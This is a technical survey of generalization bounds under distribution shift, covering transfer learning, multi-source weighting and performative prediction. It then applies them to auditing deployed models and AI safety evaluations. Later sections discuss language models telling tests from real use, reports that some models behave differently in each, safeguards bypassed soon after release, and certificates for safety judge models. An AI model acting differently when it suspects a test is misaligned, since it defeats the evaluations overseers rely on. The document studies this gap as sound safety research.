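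| Weight on the target, $\alpha$ | Bound on the gap | True gap | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (source only) | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 0.09 (every example counts equally) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.075 | 0.072 |
| 1 (target only) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The excess risk is lowest at

$$\alpha=\frac{\delta^2+1/n}{\delta^2+1/n+1/m},$$

which is 0.72 here. At this weight the excess risk is $1/(m+k)$ with $k=1/(\delta^2+1/n)\approx3.85$, so the 100 source values are worth 3.85 target values. Even unlimited source data would be worth only four.

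As target data grow, the best $1-\alpha$ shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. Wu and colleagues also advise letting $\alpha$ approach 1 at such a rate. They mention weighting every data point equally when data are limited, but in this example that is worse than ignoring the source.

The bound is a poor guide for choosing $\alpha$, because it is lowest when training ignores the source. It limits the gap between the target risk and a training loss that also changes with $\alpha$, so a smaller gap doesn't imply a better model.

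Wu and colleagues also propose an algorithm, InfoBoost, that gives each example its own weight. It lowers the weight of source examples that look unlike the target and of examples whose removal changes the model a lot. These rules are heuristics inspired by the bound. InfoBoost beat its competitors in most of the tests that Wu and colleagues ran.

### Bounding the excess risk

Let $w^*$ be the best target model in the class. The excess risk splits into three parts:

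$$R_Q(W)-R_Q(w^*)=\big[R_Q(W)-\hat R_\alpha(W)\big]+\big[\hat R_\alpha(W)-\hat R_\alpha(w^*)\big]+\big[\hat R_\alpha(w^*)-R_Q(w^*)\big].$$

The previous bound covers the first part. The second is never positive, because $W$ minimizes the training loss. The third averages to $(1-\alpha)\big(R_P(w^*)-R_Q(w^*)\big)$, since $w^*$ may look worse on source data than it really is. Because nobody knows $w^*$, Wu and colleagues replace this difference with its worst case over the class and add

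$$(1-\alpha)\sup_w\big|R_P(w)-R_Q(w)\big|$$

to the bound on the gap.

In the Gaussian example this term is infinite unless $\alpha=1$, because $w$ can be any real number. The proof uses the difference only at $w^*$, where it is 0.25, so the bound for source-only training becomes $0.89+0.25=1.14$, more than four times the true excess risk of 0.26. For a bounded loss, $\sqrt{2r^2D(P\|Q)}$ can replace the supremum.

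### Removing the square root

The central condition leads to a better result. Write $\xi(w,z)=\ell(w,z)-\ell(w^*,z)$ for the excess loss on one example. The condition requires constants $\eta>0$ and $0<c\le1$ such that

$$\ln\mathbb{E}_{P_W\otimes Q}\,e^{-\eta\,\xi(W,Z)}\le-c\,\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{P_W\otimes Q}\,\xi(W,Z).$$

The left side is large if the trained model does much better than $w^*$ on some target examples. The condition therefore requires such examples to be rare, and even rarer when the trained model is only slightly worse than $w^*$ on average.

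Putting $f=-\eta\,\xi$ into the Donsker–Varadhan inequality and applying the condition gives, for each source example,

$$c\,\mathbb{E}_{P_W\otimes Q}\,\xi\le\mathbb{E}_{P_{W,Z_i}}\xi+\frac{I(W;Z_i)+D(P\|Q)}\eta.$$

The expectation on the left is the excess risk. For source-only training, averaging over the examples gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_Q(W)-R_Q(w^*)\big]\le\frac1{c\,\eta\,n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(I(W;Z_i)+D(P\|Q)\big)+\frac1c\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R_S(W)-\hat R_S(w^*)\big].$$

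The bound no longer has the worst-case term. If $I(W;Z_i)$ falls like $1/n$, the learning term does too, whereas under a square root it would fall only like $1/\sqrt n$. Wu and colleagues also give a weaker condition that leads to rates between these two.

In the Gaussian example with unlimited source data, they use $\eta=\tfrac14$ and $c=\tfrac12$. The first term is then $4\delta^2$ and the second is $-2\delta^2$, which gives the earlier bound of $2\delta^2$, twice the true excess risk of $\delta^2$. Dropping the second term, which is never positive for a model that minimizes the training loss, would leave $4\delta^2$. The factor of two between the bound and the true excess risk comes from the choice of $\eta$. Any $\eta$ below $\tfrac12$ works with $c=1-2\eta$, and the bound becomes $\delta^2/(2\eta)$, which approaches the true excess risk as $\eta$ approaches $\tfrac12$.

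The gain can be large for error rates too. Suppose some classifier in the class makes no errors on the target. The excess loss is then 0 or 1, and the condition holds for every $\eta$ with $c\,\eta=1-e^{-\eta}$. Letting $\eta$ grow, we find that a model with the lowest possible training error has an average target error of at most the average of $I(W;Z_i)+D(P\|Q)$ over $i$. A shift of 0.01 nats then adds one percentage point to the bound, compared with seven for the square-root bound.

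The faster bound is no better for choosing $\alpha$. With the 10 target values included, it gives 0.44 at $\alpha=0.72$ and 0.22 at $\alpha=1$, although $\alpha=0.72$ has the lower excess risk. The shift term in the bound is proportional to $1-\alpha$, but the excess risk the shift causes is proportional to $(1-\alpha)^2$.

### Starting from a source model

Sometimes the developer has a model trained on source data but not the data themselves. Kuzborskij and Orabona (2013), in *Stability and Hypothesis Transfer Learning*, analyse a simple way to reuse such a model $g$ for predicting a number. The developer fits a linear correction $u$ to the source model's errors on $m$ target examples by minimizing

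$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\big(u\cdot X'_j+g(X'_j)-Y'_j\big)^2+\lambda\|u\|^2,$$

and then predicts $g(x)+u\cdot x$, with the correction clipped to $[-C,C]$. If $g$ is itself linear and there is no clipping, this is the same as regularizing towards the source model's weights instead of towards zero.

With $u=0$, the objective is just the source model's error on the target sample. The best $u$ can't do worse, so its expected squared length is at most $R_Q(g)/\lambda$. A source model that already works well on the target therefore needs only a small correction, and a single example can't change a small correction much. For inputs of length at most 1, removing one target example changes the loss on average by at most

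$$\frac4{m\lambda}\Big(2+\frac1{m\lambda}\Big)\Big(\min\{R_Q(g)/\lambda,\,C^2\}+R_Q(g)\Big).$$

With 1,000 target examples labelled $\pm1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, this limit is 0.009 if the source model has a squared error of 0.01 on the target ($C=2$). Without a source model, it is 0.16 ($C=1$).

In this bound, the source model's target risk multiplies the whole expression, whereas the divergences in other bounds add a fixed amount. The developer can estimate this risk from the target labels. Kuzborskij and Orabona also show that a bad source model does not change the rate at which the bound shrinks with $m$, though it can make the constant worse. For example, a source model that always predicts 1 when half the labels are $-1$ raises the bound to 0.48.

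They use this stability to justify checking the model by leave-one-out error, which tests on each target example a model trained without that example. The developer can then use all the labels for both training and checking. However, the theorem's constants are too large to certify the target risk. In the same example, it bounds the root-mean-square difference between leave-one-out error and target risk by 0.66 with the good source model and 1.4 without one. The theorem does explain why tuning on a small target sample works better when the source model is good.

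*Fast Rates by Transferring from Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2014) objects that the bound assumes one fixed source model, which could be arbitrarily bad, and provides no way to exclude it. *Hypothesis Transfer Learning with Surrogate Classification Losses* (2023) applies the stability approach to classification.

### How many target labels source data are worth

The source data in the Gaussian example were never worth more than four target values, because the best source model was wrong for the target. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, study classification when the same classifier is best for both. Let $\mathcal E_P(w)$ and $\mathcal E_Q(w)$ be the excess risks under source and target. They measure the shift by the transfer exponent, the smallest $\rho$ for which some constant $C$ satisfies

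$$\mathcal E_Q(w)^\rho\le C\,\mathcal E_P(w)\quad\text{for every }w\text{ in the class.}$$

For example, suppose the classifiers are thresholds on a line and target inputs are spread evenly around the correct threshold. If the density of source inputs is proportional to their distance from the correct threshold, then a threshold that is off by $t$ has a target error proportional to $t$ but a source error proportional to $t^2$. The exponent is therefore 2, and detecting small mistakes takes many source examples.

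Up to constants and logarithms, the best guaranteed excess risk for a class of VC dimension $d$ is

$$\min\Big\{\Big(\frac dn\Big)^{1/((2-\beta_P)\rho)},\ \Big(\frac dm\Big)^{1/(2-\beta_Q)}\Big\},$$

where $\beta_P$ and $\beta_Q$ lie between 0 and 1 and are larger when the labels are less noisy. If both domains are equally noisy, $n$ source labels are worth about $n^{1/\rho}$ target labels, ignoring $d$. With $\rho=2$, 10,000 source labels are worth 100 target labels. The exponent can also be below 1, when source inputs concentrate near the correct threshold, and a source label is then worth more than a target label.

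This rate has no fixed shift term, so more source data can bring the excess risk to zero even when a divergence is large. For example, if source inputs are uniform on $[0,2]$, target inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and the correct threshold is ½, then $D(P\|Q)$ is infinite, but the exponent is still 1 and source data are as good as target data up to a constant. However, a developer can't determine the exponent from the inputs alone, and must separately justify the assumption that source and target share a best classifier.

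Because the formula takes a minimum, a developer could do about as well as possible by ignoring one of the two samples, but knowing which one to ignore is harder. Using held-out target labels to choose between a source-trained and a target-trained model adds an error of order $1/\sqrt m$, which can be much larger than the best rate. Hanneke and Kpotufe instead minimize the source error among the models whose target error is not significantly worse than the lowest found. This achieves the best rate without knowledge of $\rho$.

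They also consider what the labels cost. In a nearly noise-free problem with $\rho=2$, reaching an excess risk of 1% takes on the order of 100 target labels or 10,000 source labels, again ignoring $d$. Source labels are then the better choice only if each costs less than a hundredth as much as a target label. In their procedure, the learner buys both kinds in growing batches and uses unlabelled target data to decide when to stop. The total cost is close to that of using only whichever kind is cheaper overall.

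### When the two samples complement each other

Combining source and target samples can work far better than using either alone. Suppose two kinds of classifier fit the source perfectly, one using lesion size and the other using the image background. On the target, the background classifier is wrong 25% of the time. Even unlimited source data can't show which to use, but with 11 target labels, there is about a 96% probability that at least one reveals an error by the background classifier. The source data can then set the exact threshold for lesion size, which the 11 labels alone could set only roughly.

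Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, call this the strong transfer regime. In the weak regime, the best rate is no better than that of the more informative sample alone. They prove that problems with a convex loss and a convex class of models, such as linear regression, are always in the weak regime. The Gaussian example fits this result, since combining the samples lowered the excess risk from 0.10 to 0.072, and no mixture could more than halve it.

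They also show that two common methods, training on the pooled data and using target labels to choose between a source-trained and a target-trained model, can fail to reach even the weak rate. Their alternative keeps every model statistically compatible with both samples and comes close to the best rate in both regimes. The procedure is mostly theoretical, but for linear regression it reduces to an efficiently solvable convex problem.

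Choosing the class of models at the same time is even harder. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (2023) shows that for some problems, no procedure can match one that knows the distributions, and the difference in rates can be arbitrarily large.

### Several sources

With several sources, the developer has to weight each one. In *Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) derive the best weights for large samples when the source and target parameters are close. For a single source in the Gaussian example, their formula gives each source value $1/(1+n\delta^2)=1/26$ of the weight of a target value, which is the same as $\alpha=0.72$.

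For several sources with variance 1, let $\delta_k$ be the difference between source $k$'s mean and the target's, and let $n_k$ be its sample size. The developer chooses non-negative shares $a_k$ that add up to 1 and minimize

$$t=\sum_k\frac{a_k^2}{n_k}+\Big(\sum_k a_k\delta_k\Big)^2.$$

Together the sources are then worth $1/t$ target values. For example, two sources of 100 values each are worth 3.9 target values if both means are 0.5 too high, but 200 if one mean is 0.5 too high and the other 0.5 too low, because the errors cancel.

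Zhang and colleagues also prove that, with the best weights, discarding source data never helps. But the best weights depend on the differences $\delta_k$, which the developer must estimate from the target sample. With 10 target values, the standard error of the target mean is 0.32, so even the sign of a half-unit difference is uncertain. For neural networks, Zhang and colleagues alternate between training the model and recomputing the weights from its current parameters. With 10 labelled images per class, this improved average accuracy over strong baselines by 1.3% on one image benchmark and 1.4% on another.

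Chakraborty and Maity (2026), in *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, calculate how much a developer loses by not knowing which sources are useful. They compare an estimator that lacks this knowledge with an oracle that knows an upper limit on each source's bias, and take the worst-case ratio of their mean squared errors. With one source, the ratio is about 1, up to logarithms. With a fixed number of sources, at least two, it is of order

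$$\max\Big\{\frac n{d\,m},\,1\Big\},$$

where each source has $n$ examples, the target has $m$, and $d$ is now the number of parameters.

To see where this ratio comes from, suppose one of two large sources matches the target exactly and the other differs slightly. The oracle uses the matching source, with an error of order $d/n$. The developer can estimate both sources' parameters precisely but has only the target sample to decide between them. That decision depends only on the direction of the line between the two sources, along which the target sample has an error of order $1/m$. Dividing $1/m$ by $d/n$ gives the ratio. With 10 parameters, 100 target examples and 10,000 examples per source, the developer's error can be about ten times the oracle's, ignoring constants.

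More source data increase this ratio, because they help the oracle more than the developer. More target labels reduce it, and outside knowledge about the sources can too. Chakraborty and Maity give estimators with a lower ratio for cases where the developer can rank the sources by similarity to the target, where the sources form a few clusters, or where the useless sources are far enough from the target for a simple test to reject them.

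## Judging a guarantee for a deployed model

Suppose a company sells a classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and its brochure says that the error rate at any new hospital is "guaranteed to be below 10%". A technical appendix gives the reasoning. The classifier got 2% of its 50,000 training images wrong. The company trained it by noisy gradient descent, which limits the learning term to 0.002 nats, and put the shift at 0.01 nats after comparing its images with those of three other hospitals. Wu and colleagues' theorem then gives

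$$0.02+\sqrt{\frac{0.002+0.01}{2}}\approx0.097.$$

The arithmetic is correct, but most of the brochure's sentence doesn't follow from it.

| Part of the claim | What supports it | What is wrong or could void it |
|---|---|---|
| "Below 10%" | Training error plus a limit on the training-to-target gap | This is the right gap, since the company held out no data |
| Training error of 2% | A measurement on one training sample | The theorem uses the average over all possible samples |
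| Learning term of 0.002 nats | A calculation from the noise, the clipping and the number of steps | Void if the company tried several settings and kept the best without counting that choice |
| Shift of 0.01 nats | An estimate from images at three hospitals | Samples give no upper limit on KL, and images alone don't show whether the labels changed |
| "Any new hospital" | Nothing | The bound covers only hospitals within 0.01 nats |
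| "Guaranteed" | A theorem about the average over training runs | This classifier may be worse than the average |

The weakest part of a guarantee for a deployed model is how it accounts for distribution shift. If the prevalence of pneumonia is 10% in the training data and 15% at the new hospital, that difference alone contributes 0.011 nats of KL divergence. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that nobody can bound error under shift without assumptions, so an auditor should expect the guarantee to rest on at least one and ask what supports it.

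The company could make a better claim with 10,000 held-out source images. If the classifier gets 2.5% of them wrong, its source error is at most 2.9% with 95% confidence. Binary KL inversion then limits the target error to 5.9% at any hospital with $D(P\|Q)\le0.01$. This bound is lower than the brochure's and applies to the classifier the company sells. It still requires the shift to stay within the limit, and it no longer holds if the company retrains the classifier or changes its decision threshold.

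### One model or the average

By Markov's inequality, an average target error of 5% allows up to a 50% chance that a given training run produces a model with at least 10% error.

High-probability bounds limit the chance of a bad run directly. Let $E$ be the event that source risk and training loss differ by at least $\eta$. If the model were independent of its sample, Hoeffding's inequality would limit the probability of $E$ to $2e^{-2n\eta^2}$ for a loss between 0 and 1. The real model depends on its sample, which can make $E$ more likely. In *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, Liu and colleagues collect inequalities that limit the increase. One known bound of this type is

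$$\Pr(E)\le 2e^{\mathcal L-2n\eta^2},$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the maximal leakage, the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the model can improve someone's chance of guessing any fact about the sample.

For the developer who picks one of 1,000 classifiers using 10,000 images, $\mathcal L$ is at most $\ln1000$, so the gap is at most 2.3 percentage points with 95% confidence. The bound on the average gap is 1.9 points. If the developer knows only that the mutual information is at most $\ln1000$, the 95% limit is 8.5 points, because mutual information is an average and a small value still allows a model to memorize a few unlucky samples.

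These limits cover only the ordinary generalization gap, so the developer has to add a limit on the effect of distribution shift for the finished model. Choosing among several certified models also requires higher confidence in each certificate. A company that certifies 20 models and sells the one with the lowest certified limit needs 99.75% confidence in each to have 95% confidence in the one it chose.

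### Rare, severe failures

A small distribution shift can make a small failure rate many times higher. The table shows how far a failure rate of one in a million on the source distribution can rise under different assumptions.

| Assumption about the shift | Highest target failure rate |
|---|---|
| No case is more than twice as common in the target | 2 in a million |
| $D(Q\Vert P)\le0.000014$ nats | 10 in a million |
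| $D(Q\Vert P)\le0.05$ nats | 0.64% |
| Total variation at most 0.01 | 1.0% |
| $D(P\Vert Q)\le0.05$ nats | 4.9% |

For a model with a 1% source error, the third assumption allowed the error to rise about fivefold, to 5.5%, but here it allows a 6,400-fold rise.

Limits on probability ratios suit rare failures better. Liu and colleagues prove an inequality that also tolerates some exceptions. For any event $E$ and any factor $\gamma\geq1$,

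$$Q(E)\le\gamma P(E)+E_\gamma(Q\|P),$$

where $E_\gamma(Q\|P)$ is the total amount by which target probabilities exceed $\gamma$ times the source probabilities. If 1 target case in 100,000 is of a kind that the source never produces, and no other case is more than twice as common as before, the failure rate is at most 12 in a million.

The source failure rate is hard to establish. Showing that it is below one in a million with 95% confidence takes about 3 million independent tests without a failure. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggest that a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one. They add that the inference may also no longer hold if other drivers become more aggressive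 around such cars.

Giving severe failures more weight in the loss doesn't solve the problem. If the loss runs from 0 to 1 and only a catastrophe has a loss of 1, a margin of 0.07 on the average loss still allows a catastrophe in 7% of cases.

### When deployment changes the target

A navigation app that predicts a traffic jam may send drivers elsewhere, so that the jam never forms. Predictions that influence their own outcomes are called performative. Let $Q(w)$ be the distribution that results from deploying model $w$. The usual assumption is that similar models cause similar responses:

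$$W_1\big(Q(w),Q(w')\big)\le\varepsilon\|w-w'\|.$$

If the source data come from a time when an older model $w_0$ was in use, then $P=Q(w_0)$, and the Wasserstein bound gives

$$R_{Q(w)}(w)\le R_P(w)+L_Z\,\varepsilon\,\|w-w_0\|.$$

A small update therefore weakens the guarantee only a little. After a large update, the developer needs good evidence about $\varepsilon$, which source data from a single model can't provide.

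Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study job centres that offer training to people predicted to be at high risk of long-term unemployment. If the training works, the predictions are wrong, so a higher error can be a sign of success. In their worst case, the people in the sample used to fit the model act as predicted while the wider population does the opposite.

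One example applies a bound to records of 60,147 Germans who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them (3%). For a model retrained on the changed records, the bound limits the loss on the original population to 0.3 nats above the training loss, with 95% confidence. The changes in the sample account for 0.29 of this. The limit is loose, since predicting 50% for everybody has a loss of only 0.69 nats. It also doesn't cover a population that reacts too. Total variation gives a simpler limit for a fixed model's error rate. If at most 3% of a population changes, the rate can change by at most 3 percentage points.

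Populations also change for outside reasons. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data at time $t$ as a mixture

$$Q_t(w)=(1-\alpha_t)\,Q(w)+\alpha_t N_t,$$

where $N_t$ doesn't depend on the model. They ask whether repeated retraining approaches a stable model, meaning one that is optimal for the data that its own deployment produces. Each round multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most $(1-\alpha_t)\varepsilon\beta/\mu$, where $\mu$ measures how strongly the loss curves as the model changes and $\beta$ how much its gradient changes with the data. If $\varepsilon\beta/\mu=1.2$ and all the data respond to the model, their result doesn't guarantee that retraining settles down. If a quarter of the data is independent of the model, the factor falls to 0.9 and the distance shrinks. But when $N_t$ changes quickly, the stable model keeps moving.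 Lee and Zrnic conclude that retraining on recent data works under mild shifts and fails under unpredictable ones.

Adding up monthly KL divergences can underestimate gradual drift. Suppose the mean of a normally distributed feature rises by 0.1 standard deviations each month. The divergence from the original distribution is 0.005 nats after one month and 0.72 after twelve, but the twelve monthly divergences add up to only 0.06. Monthly bounds on total variation or Wasserstein distance can be added to bound the total drift, because both distances obey the triangle inequality.

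Attackers can produce an extreme shift immediately. If a model fails on one input in a million, an attacker who finds such inputs can send only those, which raises the failure rate to 100% and makes $D(Q\|P)$ about 13.8 nats. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. A guarantee against attackers needs a limit on either how far they can alter an input or what share of the inputs they control. If they control at most 1% of inputs, they can add at most one percentage point to the failure rate.

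### Models that recognize tests

When a developer relies on safety tests of a language model, the tests are the source and real use is the target. A classifier that can tell them apart gives a lower limit on the total variation, as it did for the two hospitals' X-rays. Applying the same argument at every threshold shows that, for a classifier with AUC $A$,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\ge1-\sqrt{2(1-A)}.$$

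Language models can serve as that classifier. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, from a collection of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They also cite a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, which used 1,000 transcripts and nine models. The last column below applies the formula to the measured values, ignoring sampling error.

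| Measurement | AUC | Total variation is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Needham and colleagues, best overall result | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Needham and colleagues, best result on agent tasks | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Li and colleagues, weakest models | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Li and colleagues, strongest model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.89 | 0.53 |

The newest model did best in each of the three commercial model families that Li and colleagues tested. The weaker models give lower limits because they are worse at detecting the difference, so the highest figure is the most informative.

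Suppose a model passes every safety test, but the total variation between the test data and the data it meets in real use is at least 0.53. Any upper bound on its failure rate in real use that relies on total variation alone is then at least 53%. Rosenfeld and Garg's critic would do no better if it could make the same distinction between test and real-use data. The bound can't rule out that the model misbehaves in real use, but it doesn't show that it does.

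These measurements are limited because the real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. Other models had written many of the replies, and Li and colleagues found that which model wrote them explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores for real conversations. The measurements also cover only whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether they act on that recognition unprompted.

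A model's answers don't reliably show whether it can tell a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activations of the models it examined distinguished tests from real use. Yet for each of six models, more than 93.9% of the responses showed no verbal sign of awareness.

More realistic tests should help, and the UK AI Security Institute has compared its test scenarios with its own staff's coding sessions. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that it may be impossible to stop models from recognizing some tests, because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people are unlikely to give these models yet. Being given such a task could therefore be reasonable evidence of a test.

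### Numerical bounds for language models

Researchers can now compute useful bounds for some language models when there is no shift, mainly by using compression. A developer adapts an existing model by changing very few numbers, then stores the change in a short code. Few models have short codes, so the bound includes only a small penalty for choosing among them, just as the penalty for choosing among 1,000 classifiers is only $\ln1000$ nats.

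Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply this to models that check whether another model's answers are safe. If the code takes $K$ bits, including the overhead for marking its length, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_S(w)\,\|\,R_P(w)\big)\le\frac{K\ln2+\ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\delta}}{n}.$$

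In Lamb and colleagues' smallest example, the change to a model with 8 billion parameters fits in 80 bits, or 91 with overhead. If a judge model with a change this small had a training error of 10%, the bound on its error would be 10.7% with 300,567 examples and 27% with 792. Lamb and colleagues recommend the method for small datasets because it needs no held-out data. But holding out half of the 792 examples would give a bound of 14%, provided the judge trained on the other half still had a 10% error on the held-out examples.

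On BeaverTails, a dataset with 300,567 examples, the certificates for five judges ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%. The most compressed judges had test error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than judges adapted in the standard way, for which the bound was vacuous. The certificates hold with 95% confidence for the exact judge in use, but they no longer hold if the prompts, the monitored model or its system prompt change. They also require that the original model was chosen independently of the certification examples, which is hard to confirm for public datasets.

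Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, certify the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracies are 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured ones. They include a version for a different target distribution, but it needs labelled target examples and amounts to Hoeffding's inequality on a held-out test. None of the other language-model bounds described here covers distribution shift.

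An auditor also has to check which model a bound describes. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that earlier bounds for language models apply to compressed versions and may not hold for the originals.

A bound can be non-vacuous and still guarantee very little. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, at 14.84 bits, where random guessing gives 15.62 and the measured loss is 7.37. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes treating an adapted model as "certified safe" whenever its bound is below 1. The paper's own bounds lie between 0.82 and 0.92, which would allow a model to do badly most of the time.

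### Use in safety arguments

No published safety case or risk report for an AI system appears to rest on a generalization bound under distribution shift. Li and colleagues describe evaluations as the "primary evidence base for safety cases" across the industry. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says quantitative and formal methods can't yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

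The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than a hundred experts, treats the gap between tests and deployment as a current problem. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's website, cites the report for the finding that current evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* adds that some models can tell evaluation from deployment and behave differently in each.

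Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't close this gap, because it relies on the test inputs being similar enough to those in deployment. They mention a better theory of generalization as one way to get stronger bounds from tests. For high-stakes systems, they propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model.

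The world model then plays the role of the shift limit. Suppose a proof shows that a system fails at most once in a million cases under the world model, but the model's probabilities differ from reality by a total variation of 0.01. The proof then guarantees only that the real failure rate is at most about 1%. To address this kind of error, Dalrymple and colleagues ask for world models that cover all relevant effects and, where feasible, are conservative. If reality is among the possibilities that the world model allows, the guarantee holds in full.

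It is hard to know whether the deployment distribution is among those the guarantee covers. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write software, argues that any formal description of the world is a model. On this view, a proof can expose assumptions and narrow the gap between the model and the world, but it can't certify that nothing relevant is missing. The paper allows an exception when people explicitly bound both what they want and the part of the world that matters.
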